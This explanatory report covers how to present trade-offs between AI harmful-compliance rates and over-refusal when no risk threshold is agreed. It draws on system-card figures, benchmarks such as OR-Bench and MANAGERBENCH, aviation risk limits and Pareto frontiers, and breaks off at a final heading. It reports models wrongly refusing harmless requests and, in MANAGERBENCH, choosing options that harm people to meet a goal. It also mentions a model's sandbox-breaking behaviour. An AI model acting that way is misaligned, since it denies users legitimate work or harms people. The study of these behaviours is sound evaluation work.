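# Reporting Trade-offs Between AI Safety and Capability Metrics When No Threshold Is Agreed

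## What is the reporting problem, and why is there no agreed threshold?

Before a company releases a new AI model, it tests the model on many measures and publishes the results in a document called a system card, model card or model report. Some measures concern harm, such as how often the model helps someone write malware, and others concern usefulness. The two can conflict, since a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. There is usually no agreed limit on how much harmful help is tolerable, or on how much loss of usefulness is acceptable to reduce it. The reporting problem is how to present such results so that readers can see the conflict and the value judgements behind any claim that one version is better than another.

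Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is a small example of the difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports tests in Claude Code, a tool in which a model writes and runs software on a user's behalf. Testers gave the model two sets of 61 requests about computer security and ran each request ten times. The requests in one set broke Anthropic's usage rules by asking for malware, code for taking websites offline, or software for monitoring people without their consent. Those in the other set were sensitive but permitted, such as scanning a network or testing a website for weak points. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests, compared with 76.60% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate on the permitted requests was 91.55%, compared with 97.33% for Sonnet 4.6.

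Anthropic called these results mixed, which is fair. It also wrote that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests "much more reliably", with a "slight corresponding increase" in wrongful refusals. That wording fits the changes in percentage points, which were about 16 and 6 respectively. It fits the ratios less well, because harmful help fell to a third of its old level while failures on permitted work roughly tripled. Both readings are correct, so choosing an adjective like "slight" involves some weighing of the two changes on the reader's behalf.

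The trade-off also depends on what share of requests are malicious. The test sets contain equal numbers of malicious and legitimate requests, but real traffic may not be evenly split. If half of all such requests were malicious, moving from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 would add about 0.4 failed legitimate tasks for each harmful one prevented. If one in a hundred were malicious, the figure would be about 36. Whether 36 is too many depends on how bad the prevented harm is and how much the lost work mattered, neither of which the test measured.

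### Metrics and settings

A safety metric measures harmful behaviour or its avoidance. The safety metric discussed here is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, which was 7.63% for Sonnet 5 in Claude Code and 23.40% for Sonnet 4.6. A capability metric measures how well a model completes legitimate tasks. By this definition, the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model declines, is a capability metric, although Anthropic reports it in its chapters on safety. Sonnet 5 failed 8.45% of the permitted requests in Claude Code, so its over-refusal rate there is at most 8.45%, because a model can also accept a task and fail to complete it correctly.

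Some scores can count as either safety or capability metrics. For example, skill at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic treats this skill as a source of risk in the Sonnet 5 card. In November 2026, however, the company advertised that its newer Mythos 5.2 had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

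Every rate is also measured in one setting, meaning a specific configuration of a model, including its safeguards, reasoning effort, system prompt and tools. (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's input.) Anthropic ran a broader set of harmful and harmless requests, in seven languages, through the bare model on its programming interface, or API. It then ran them again with a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, its chat website. The table shows these results beside those from Claude Code, with Anthropic's safety scores inverted so that lower is better in every column.

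| Setting | Harmful requests assisted, Sonnet 4.6 | Harmful requests assisted, Sonnet 5 | Harmless requests refused or failed, Sonnet 4.6 | Harmless requests refused or failed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | 2.29% | 3.35% | 0.40% | 0.59% |
| claude.ai system prompt | 1.71% | 0.80% | 0.99% | 1.54% |
| Claude Code, security requests | 23.40% | 7.63% | 2.67% | 8.45% |

On the bare API, Sonnet 5 gives more harmful answers than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic traced the extra harmful answers mainly to conversations about illegal drugs, where advice on reducing harm sometimes went as far as specific doses. With the claude.ai prompt, Sonnet 5 gives fewer harmful answers than Sonnet 4.6 but still refuses more harmless requests. Whether Sonnet 5 is safer therefore depends on the setting. These figures also exclude the effect of the separate filters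 that Anthropic runs around the model in its products.

Those filters can reduce a score to zero. On CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, Sonnet 5 succeeded on 52.7% of tasks with all safeguards off and on none with the default ones on. Outside testers had the same problem with Claude Fable 5, a more powerful Anthropic model whose filters hand certain requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted the substitute answers and published a blended score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

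### Measuring, judging and choosing

Reports of this kind tend to combine three tasks that risk managers keep separate: measuring a risk, judging whether it is acceptable, and choosing between courses of action. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares practice in frontier AI (general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks) with established risk standards, and points out that an organisation should have criteria for all three tasks before it assesses anything. For Sonnet 5, the measurement is the 7.63%, the judgement is whether that is low enough, and the choice is whether to release the model as it is, keep selling the old one, restrict the security features or train the model further.

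An acceptance threshold is a level of risk or performance, fixed in advance, that decides whether a system may be released or used. Suppose a regulator had ruled that a coding agent may carry out at most 10% of malicious requests like those in Anthropic's test. Sonnet 5 would pass and Sonnet 4.6 would fail, and nobody would first need to argue about their performance on permitted tasks. The same measurements would lead to different decisions under other limits. With a limit of 25%, both would pass, and a customer might well prefer the older model because it did better on permitted tasks. With a limit of 5%, neither could be sold.

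A threshold therefore turns part of a trade-off into a constraint, but several options may meet it, which leaves a choice among them. Risk standards offer techniques for making that choice, including cost-benefit analysis and methods that weigh several criteria at once, though Ziosi and colleagues regard their suitability for frontier AI as largely untested. Cost-benefit analysis in particular works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms cannot be quantified.

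When no threshold is agreed, developers still judge whether results are acceptable, but they do so in the wording of their reports. In the summary of its Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic wrote that the model "poses very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". (Alignment risk is, roughly, the danger that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.) The sentence compares the model with earlier ones, but it also judges the risk to be "very low", and a reader who wants to check that judgement needs to know what level would have counted as too high. Similarly, readers can judge the Claude Code results for themselves only if they have both rates for the same setting, some idea of what the test contained and how uncertain the numbers are, and the developer's reasons for thinking the result good enough.

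### Why frontier AI lacks acceptance thresholds

In mature industries, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept before it analyses a system. If the analysis shows a higher risk, the organisation adds protections and assesses the system again. The criteria for acceptable risk combine how bad an outcome is with how likely it is. In an example that Ziosi and colleagues take from earlier work, British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

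Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are levels of skill that, once a model reaches them, oblige the company to add particular protections. They serve as a proxy for likelihood and severity without specifying either. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic conceded that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold. It had treated earlier, weaker models as though they did, applied matching safeguards to Sonnet 5, and judged the remaining catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible". That may be a sensible way to handle a poorly understood danger, but the threshold triggered safeguards without settling whether to release the model, and Anthropic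 gave no figure for the remaining risk that an outsider could compare with a limit.

Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the model's circumstances, such as who is trying to misuse it and with what other tools. Two equally capable models can therefore pose quite different risks. Some harms, such as discrimination, may not show up in capability tests.

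Companies also apply the thresholds in different ways. Meta has used them as points at which it would withhold a model or stop its development, for example, while Anthropic and OpenAI apply stricter safeguards at each successive threshold. Developers often leave out the safety margin called for in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company's framework made vague and discretionary promises to bring risk to an "acceptable" level. Readers who know that two companies have each cleared their own thresholds therefore learn little about which model is riskier.

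Developers also disagree about the baseline. Many report marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with a baseline such as human performance, the world at an earlier date, a competitor's model or the company's own previous model. The comparison of Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 uses the company's own previous model. This helps a customer decide whether to upgrade, but a long series of such comparisons can hide a large rise in total risk, since each model may be only slightly riskier than the one before. European transport regulation also has a relative rule, under which a new system may add no more risk than the existing state of the art. According to Ziosi and colleagues, frontier AI lacks a baseline that all the companies share.

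Adding up the separate risks is harder still. Sonnet 5 improved sharply on malicious coding requests and stayed level on malicious computer use, where it refused 84.68% of harmful tasks, compared with 84.82% for Sonnet 4.6. On a standard test of social bias, its accuracy on questions with a clear answer was 72.4%, down from 88.1% for the older model, almost entirely because it answered "cannot be determined" when the passage had given the answer. Risk managers have methods for deciding whether such a mix of results is acceptable overall. One is a weighted sum of all the risks; another is the principle "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a higher risk in one place if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Both methods assume that someone can express biased answers and malware on a common scale. Ziosi and colleagues found that, in their frameworks,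 developers tend to judge risks one at a time and either omit the overall verdict or leave it implicit. There is not even agreement on whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

These problems stem from weak measurements. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings tested. Other evaluators told NPR that their field has no standards for what a report must include or may leave out. If a model's rate of harmful compliance in a test does not predict its rate in use, a model could meet a 10% limit and still do more damage than one that failed it.

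### How aviation got its number

Aviation is the usual contrast, because a regulator, rather than each manufacturer, decides how much risk is tolerable. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft system safety, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets lower permitted probabilities for failures with worse consequences. A failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people should occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. A failure that would cause multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft, should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

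The billion has a traceable history. In the 1960s British regulators, working on the certification of Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that a tenth of those came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of one in 10 million hours for all such causes together. Checking that total directly proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally:

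10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA states that its probability values for catastrophic failures are not goals or expectations for accident rates, although Ziosi and colleagues describe the agency as setting the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The values apply to each catastrophic failure condition separately. They are guidance, and an applicant can use other means to show that such failures are "extremely improbable", as the underlying regulation requires. Meeting the values is also not enough, because no single failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever its probability.

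The steps in the Concorde calculation used a known accident rate, a rough share of accidents due to design, and a bounded list of ways to fail, none of which AI has yet. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, reports that no major jurisdiction has publicly determined an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. For uses such as emergency response and urgent medical triage, there is no consensus on an acceptable rate and no accident record from which to derive one.

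That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Concorde figures were also rough. The tenth was an estimate and the hundred an assumption. The FAA has kept the result because, in its view, aircraft designed under the combined guidance have proved acceptably safe in service. Aviation had an authority entitled to pick a number, and flights to check it against. It also applied the number only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as a worn valve. Chatbot misuse is harder to control this way because a person who wants malware can keep rewording the request until something works.

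### What a threshold for one hazard leaves open

Even if governments agreed on a tolerable level of risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, most of the trade-offs in a system card would still have no threshold. A limit on that risk would not determine how much harmless work a company may block to stay under it.

Fable 5 shows this trade-off in practice. The model has the hacking skill of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had judged too capable to release to the general public, so the company surrounded it with strict filters. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI reports in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the system switched him to a weaker model when he asked "What is protein?" The question soon went through normally. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic says it redrew the boundary of its biology filter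 with advice from inside and outside experts, then retrained the filter so that far fewer harmless questions would trigger it.

For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose what it called "a wider safety margin" on cybersecurity because the model's skills had grown, and accepted that the filters would still block some harmless or borderline uses. With Fable 5.2, in November 2026, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with 5.1 in early testing and described the safeguards as equally robust, Help Net Security reported. If the safeguards were equally robust, users benefited without any loss of safety. But the 55% covers all blocks, both justified and mistaken, so it doesn't measure the change in the over-refusal rate or show how many harmless requests the filters still block.

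## Do safety and capability metrics really pull against each other?

Improving a safety metric sometimes worsens a capability metric. In the Claude Code results for Sonnet 5, harmful help fell while failures on permitted work rose. But the changes to Fable's filters suggest that a developer can cut wrongful refusals without giving up much protection. To look for a general pattern, some researchers score many models on both kinds of metric and check whether the safer ones are less useful. Others change one model and measure how both scores change. Their results conflict, and much of the conflict comes from their choices of prompts, models and judges.

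### Comparisons across many models

The best-known evidence of a conflict comes from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 32 models from eight families. It measured how often each model refused toxic requests and how often it refused harmless requests that look toxic. For the harmless set, a language model wrote toxic requests and then rewrote each one as a safe request that might still trigger a refusal. One rewritten request asks for legitimate ways to protect assets from being discovered. A panel of three other models then filtered out rewrites that were still harmful.

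Models that refused more of the toxic requests also refused more of the harmless ones. The Spearman correlation, which compares how the models rank on two measures and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.89. On about 1,000 especially difficult harmless requests, refusal rates ranged from 3.0% for Llama-3.1-70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1.

The figure of 0.89 partly reflects how the researchers chose those requests. They picked the difficult thousand from a pool of 80,000 because several leading models had refused them, and they acknowledge that this amplifies the result. It may also have made labelling errors more common in the thousand than in the full pool. They estimate that up to 1.8% of the requests that passed the filter were toxic, which could mean about 1,400 of the 80,000. Cautious models would refuse such requests, and the test would count these correct refusals as mistakes.

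*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models and newly generated requests. Its harmful requests are based on a database of real AI incidents, and its harmless ones on Wikipedia material close to sensitive subjects. The paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.836 between safety and over-refusal, although its published scores for all 24 models give about 0.77. The Qwen 3.5 models handled 98–99% of the harmful requests safely but answered only 78–84% of the harmless ones. Gemini 3 answered every harmless request but handled only 55.5% of the harmful ones safely. Claude 4.5 was one of the exceptions, scoring 93.2% on the harmful requests and 96.8% on the harmless ones.

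Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, came to the opposite conclusion. They ran 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on four public sets of prompts, and used another model to sort the answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. If there were a trade-off, models that refused more harmless requests would tend to comply with fewer harmful ones, giving a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.032, which is practically zero, so they concluded that the two failings are largely independent.

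### Why the correlations differ

The disagreement is smaller than these numbers suggest. The −0.032 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how well the data fit a straight line and is sensitive to extreme values. The sample included one extreme outlier, Airavata, a small Indian model that refused 40.70% of harmless requests but still carried out 11.70% of harmful ones. Without Airavata, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.40. A rank correlation, which the other two teams used, is about −0.31 even with Airavata included. With so few models, these negative correlations could be due to chance, but they point towards a trade-off.

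The harmless requests were also easier. Al Hasan and Biswas used OR-Bench prompts too, but their narrow error margins imply that they drew on the full pool of 80,000 rather than the difficult thousand. Most of their models refused less than 10% of these requests, so refusal rates varied less and a correlation would be harder to detect.

Even tests with the same purpose can rank models differently on overcaution. Deniz and colleagues compared their new set of harmless requests with older sets. OR-Bench ranked the models much as theirs did, with a correlation of 0.779. The ranking from XSTest, a smaller, hand-written set with questions such as how to "kill" a Python process, had a weak negative correlation with theirs, at −0.246.

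Measuring harm is harder than measuring refusal. Most people can tell whether a model has declined a request, but they may disagree about an answer that opens with a warning and then gives partial help. Model judges have the same difficulty. Al Hasan and Biswas compared a Llama judge with a Qwen judge and found that their over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, while their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On one set of hate-speech prompts, the Llama judge put the harmful compliance of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.11% and the Qwen judge at 1.12%.

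Random error in a measurement weakens its correlation with everything else. If agreement between the judges is a fair guide to reliability, even a perfect relationship between the two rates would show up as a correlation of only

√(0.990 × 0.356) ≈ 0.59.

Poor judging could therefore make a strong trade-off look moderate, but it could not by itself reduce one to −0.032. Judges also do not always disagree this much. The two safety judges in SSP-Bench ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968.

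A small sample of models can produce a trade-off by accident. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over several steps. In the first seven models tested, those that did least of the harmful tasks they were given tended to be worse at recognising harmless activity as harmless. The correlation was −0.64, but with 18 models it was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the larger sample was unstable, since leaving out one developer's models could move the correlation to −0.22 or +0.39.

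These comparisons are all observational. Models from different companies differ in size, age, training data and policy on what to refuse, while models from the same company tend to resemble one another. SSP-Bench includes four sizes of Gemma 3 and several of Qwen 3.5, so its 24 models amount to fewer than 24 independent cases. If cautious companies set both refusal rates high and permissive companies set both low, the rates will be strongly correlated across companies, even if each company could have done better on both. In OR-Bench, for example, the GPT-4 models refused far more toxic requests than the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but about the same small share of harmless ones.

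### Changing one model at a time

A better test compares the same model before and after a single change. Cui and colleagues gave four models a system prompt that told them to be both helpful and safe. All four refused more toxic requests and more harmless ones, but in different proportions. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more toxic requests and around 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused around 20% more toxic requests and only around 10% more harmless ones. The researchers also tried several published defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and most of these defences raised both refusal rates too.

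In Anthropic's figures for Sonnet 5, adding the claude.ai system prompt to the bare model cut harmful answers by 2.55 percentage points and raised wrongful refusals by 0.95 points. For Sonnet 4.6, the prompt cut harmful answers by 0.58 points and raised wrongful refusals by 0.59 points. Both models showed a trade-off, but the prompt added nearly three times as many wrongful refusals per harmful answer prevented in Sonnet 4.6 as in Sonnet 5, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

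In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) varied the training itself. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate but carry some risk. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. A separate model graded each attempt for safety and for helpfulness, each on a scale from 0 to 3.

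Plaut trained four small open-weight models with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of attempts at the same task and pushes it towards the better one. Some versions were trained on the safety grades, some on the helpfulness grades, some on one and then the other, and some on the average of the two. Plaut used half the tasks for training and the other half for testing. Each trained model was scored by a different grader from the one that graded its training data, so a model could not score well merely by learning one grader's quirks.

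Plaut found that training that raised safety generally lowered helpfulness. A straight line fitted to the changes in the two scores had an R² of 0.77, and training on both at once produced another point on the same line. There was no clear Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one metric without a loss on the other. Models trained for safety first kept, on average, 84% of their safety gains after helpfulness training, whereas early helpfulness gains almost vanished after safety training.

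This is the clearest evidence of a trade-off within a single model, but it doesn't show that safe agents must be less helpful. Across the attempts in the training data, the two grades were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01). One grader scored GPT-5.1, which Plaut tested without further training, higher than Llama 3.1 8B on both helpfulness (2.60 vs. 2.25) and safety (2.51 vs. 1.39). An agent that looks up the missing information and then acts will usually get full marks on both. The trained models did not learn such strategies, although the data included examples.

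Plaut leaves open whether the cause was the training method, a shortage of data or a real conflict between the two aims. There were far fewer usable pairs for training on both aims, which may explain its poor results. The study also covers only one benchmark and one training method, and none of its four models was near the state of the art.

### Cases in which both improved

Harmful compliance fell across three versions of Qwen without a lasting rise in over-refusal. In Al Hasan and Biswas's OR-Bench results for the 7-billion-parameter model, harmful compliance fell from 4.30% in Qwen 1.5 to 0.33% in Qwen 2, but over-refusal rose from 0.85% to 2.91% of harmless requests. In Qwen 2.5, harmful compliance fell to 0.16% and over-refusal to 0.80%. Comparing only the first two versions would have shown a trade-off, most of which disappeared in the third.

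OpenAI has tried to achieve such gains with "safe-completions", a training method introduced with GPT-5 in 2025 that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within a safety policy. When a model can only comply or refuse, misjudging the user's intent leads to either harm or a wrongful refusal. A model trained with safe-completions might instead explain a hazardous process in general terms and leave out the details needed to carry it out. OpenAI compared its own models and reported that the method improved both safety and helpfulness, with the largest safety gains on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

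A simple count of refusals would miss much of the benefit of such answers. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a Microsoft paper, analyzes 1,250 exchanges with GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Human annotators scored each answer for harmfulness and for how well it addressed the request. Of the 1,109 answers with no harmful content, 91.1% received the top mark for relevance and 2.5% the lowest. This is a generous measure of helpfulness, because a refusal could also earn the top mark if it included an explanation and a safe alternative, and about a third of the prompts were harmless. But it does distinguish a useful reply from a stock refusal.

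### Agents that must choose between a goal and human safety

The most effective way for an agent to reach its goal may harm someone, even when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,440 scenarios in which a model acts as a manager and must choose between two options. In 1,428 of them, one option meets the goal but harms people, for example by raising crop yields in a way that injures some farm workers. The other option harms nobody but performs worse. In the other 1,012, only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture are at risk, and the sensible choice is to meet the goal. This second set helps distinguish a model that protects people from one that avoids any option described as damaging.

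| Model | Avoided harming people | Met the goal when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.87% | 12.85% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.46% | 44.07% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.02% | 84.58% |
| GPT-4o | 44.05% | 97.33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.86% | 98.32% |

When three further settings are included, the two scores rank the models in almost exactly opposite order, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A model could in principle reach 100% on both, because although each scenario forces a conflict, the two scores come from separate scenarios. When the researchers asked the models directly which option was more harmful, their answers broadly matched those of human raters, so Simhi and colleagues blame the models' priorities rather than their understanding of harm.

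The researchers then added an instruction to achieve the goal because nothing else mattered. Gemini's rate of avoiding harm to people fell from 56.02% to 0.70%, and its score on the scenarios with objects rose to 99.31%. Claude Sonnet 4 got slightly worse on both, so the instruction produced a trade-off in Gemini but not in Claude.

Gemini did better on both measures when it could reason at length than when the researchers limited its reasoning. Part of that gain may be an artefact, since the limited version often failed to answer in the required format and the researchers counted unclear answers as wrong. The two-option format also excludes responses such as asking for more information, which often scored well on both measures in Plaut's tasks. Simhi and colleagues chose this format to see which aim a model puts first when it cannot satisfy both, so their results don't show how often an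 agent at work would face that choice.

### When safety and capability rise together

A new model that improves on both safety and capability metrics may have escaped the trade-off, or the two metrics may measure much the same thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety, and they devised a way to check for it.

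They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results of each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

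| Safety benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.787 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Uses the stated facts, not a stereotype | 0.768 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round refusals | −0.314 |
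| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Does not fill gaps with a stereotype | −0.373 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's view | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general capability and the computing power used in training. Scores on others, such as the tests of sycophancy and weapons knowledge, got worse as models became more capable. Whether measured safety rises or falls with capability therefore depends on which test a developer selects.

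Sometimes the formula for a metric explains the overlap. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answers. It has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement.

The Brier score's refinement term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so the score can improve even if the model's calibration does not. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score and 0.201 with a measure of calibration error alone.

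A safety gain can be real even when the metric correlates highly with capability. If a model gives fewer dangerous answers by mistake because it knows more, its users are still better off. The correlation matters when a developer credits the gain to its safety work, or offers it as evidence that the model is safer in ways the test doesn't cover. It also affects how to interpret the social-bias result for Sonnet 5, whose accuracy fell on questions with a clear answer. Ren and colleagues' evidence suggests that such questions mainly measure general capability, so the fall may reflect the model's usefulness more than its prejudices.

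Later work supports this reading of bias tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ ranked the models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently, which is another reason not to generalise from a trade-off found on one of them.

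Wang and colleagues adjusted agents' safety scores for general knowledge. Scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. This suggests that willingness to do harm is a trait that knowledge tests do not capture. The researchers found no remaining correlation between three safety scores and success at ordinary customer-service tasks. But with about 20 models, they could expect to detect only correlations of about 0.62 or stronger, so they could have missed a moderate trade-off.

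### What a report must show before it says "trade-off"

Two metrics trade off when improving one worsens the other. Two rates for one model cannot establish this, and neither can a chart of models from different companies. The most direct evidence is a change to a single model, with everything else held constant, after which one metric improves and the other worsens by more than the error in the tests. The system-prompt results for Sonnet 5 come close to this. The Claude Code comparison between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 does not, because the models differ in many ways and we cannot tell from the figures whether the fall in harmful help caused the extra failures. A careful report would state that harmful help fell and failures rose, without claiming that one caused the other.

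To show that the trade-off was unavoidable, the developer would also have to describe the other prompts, filters and training methods it tried and give safety and capability scores for each. Even then, the claim would cover only those methods, as the improvement from Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5 illustrates.

Many safety tests cannot support either claim because they do not measure usefulness. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) puts 24 of 40 benchmarks in this category. Some scoring rules also reward excessive caution. In R-Judge, for example, a model must decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model which always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main metric, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

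Because judges disagree more about harm than about refusal, developers should also check whether their result holds with a different judge. If both metrics have improved, readers need to know how closely scores on the safety test correlate with general capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that the creators of new safety tests publish this correlation. A developer can estimate it for an existing test from earlier models' scores, but will need many models, because the pattern in Wang and colleagues' first seven quickly disappeared.

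## What does a Pareto frontier show, and what does it hide?

If one version of a model refuses more harmful requests than another and also completes more harmless tasks, it is the better choice on these two metrics for any buyer who cares about either, however they weight them. A Pareto frontier is the set of options left after removing every option that loses such a comparison. It lets a report rule out options without choosing weights, but it rules out fewer than a chart may suggest, especially when the tests are small.

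### Dominance

The standard definition appears in Li and Yao (2017), in *Dominance Move*, for problems where lower numbers are better. For scores where higher is better, option p dominates option q if

pᵢ ≥ qᵢ on every metric i, and pⱼ > qⱼ on at least one metric j.

The Pareto frontier contains every option that no other option dominates.

Suppose a developer tests five settings of one assistant and gets these invented results:

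| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless tasks completed | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 70% | Yes |
| B | 96% | 84% | Yes |
| C | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| D | 94% | 80% | No, B dominates it |
| E | 93% | 86% | Yes |

B beats D on both metrics, so the developer can drop D without deciding how many completed tasks a refused harmful request is worth. Choosing among A, B, C and E requires that decision, because in any pair of them, each beats the other on one metric.

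The frontier also shows how much safety is lost and how much usefulness is gained in moving from one setting to the next. Moving from A to B lowers refusals by 3 percentage points and raises completed tasks by 14. Moving from B to E lowers refusals by another 3 points but raises completed tasks by only 2, and moving from E to C lowers refusals by 3 more and raises completed tasks by 4. Someone might accept the first move and reject the second. If a report published only A and C, readers would see a 9-point drop in refusals and a 20-point gain in completed tasks, but they would not learn that 14 of those 20 points come from the move from A to B.

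### Five real models

In their audit of open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas highlight five models' results on the OR-Bench prompts. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests assisted | Models in this table that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | None |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | None |
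| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | Qwen, Falcon |
| Airavata | 40.70% | 11.70% | Qwen, Falcon, Llama |

DeepSeek-R1-7B helped with nearly 30% of the harmful requests, but it is on the frontier because it refused about half a percentage point fewer harmless requests than Qwen-2.5-7B. Hardly anyone would accept that trade-off, so being on the frontier doesn't make a model a good choice. In the invented example, a setting that refused every request would score (100, 0) and would also be on the frontier, because no other setting refuses all the harmful requests. Being off the frontier is more informative, because on these figures a buyer who chose Qwen over Airavata would give up nothing on either metric.

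The frontier also depends on which models are compared. In Al Hasan and Biswas's full results for OR-Bench, only Mistral-7B (0.04% over-refusal, 13.79% harmful compliance) and Qwen-2.5-32B (0.17% over-refusal, 0.00% harmful compliance) are undominated. All five models in the table drop off the frontier because Qwen-2.5-32B dominates them. A developer that chose the comparison models could put a mediocre model on the frontier by leaving out the best ones.

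The frontier also changes with the prompts. ToxiGen is a set of statements about demographic groups, about half of them toxic. The models on its frontier are Qwen-2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, although Mistral-7B beats DeepSeek-R1-32B on both OR-Bench metrics. On XSTest, the only model on the frontier is Qwen-2.5-72B, which scored zero on both kinds of error.

When models tie on a metric, the frontier can depend on how dominance is defined. Falcon and Qwen-2.5-32B both gave no harmful answers on OR-Bench, but Falcon refused far more harmless requests, so Qwen-2.5-32B dominates it under the standard definition. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) use a stricter rule, under which one model must beat another on every metric to dominate it. They argue that a user who cares only about the tied metric has no performance reason to discard either model. Their rule expands the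 OR-Bench frontier from two models to six, including Llama-2-7B, which refused 10.38% of the harmless requests. Safety tests often produce ties at zero, so a report should state which rule it uses.

### A published frontier for agents

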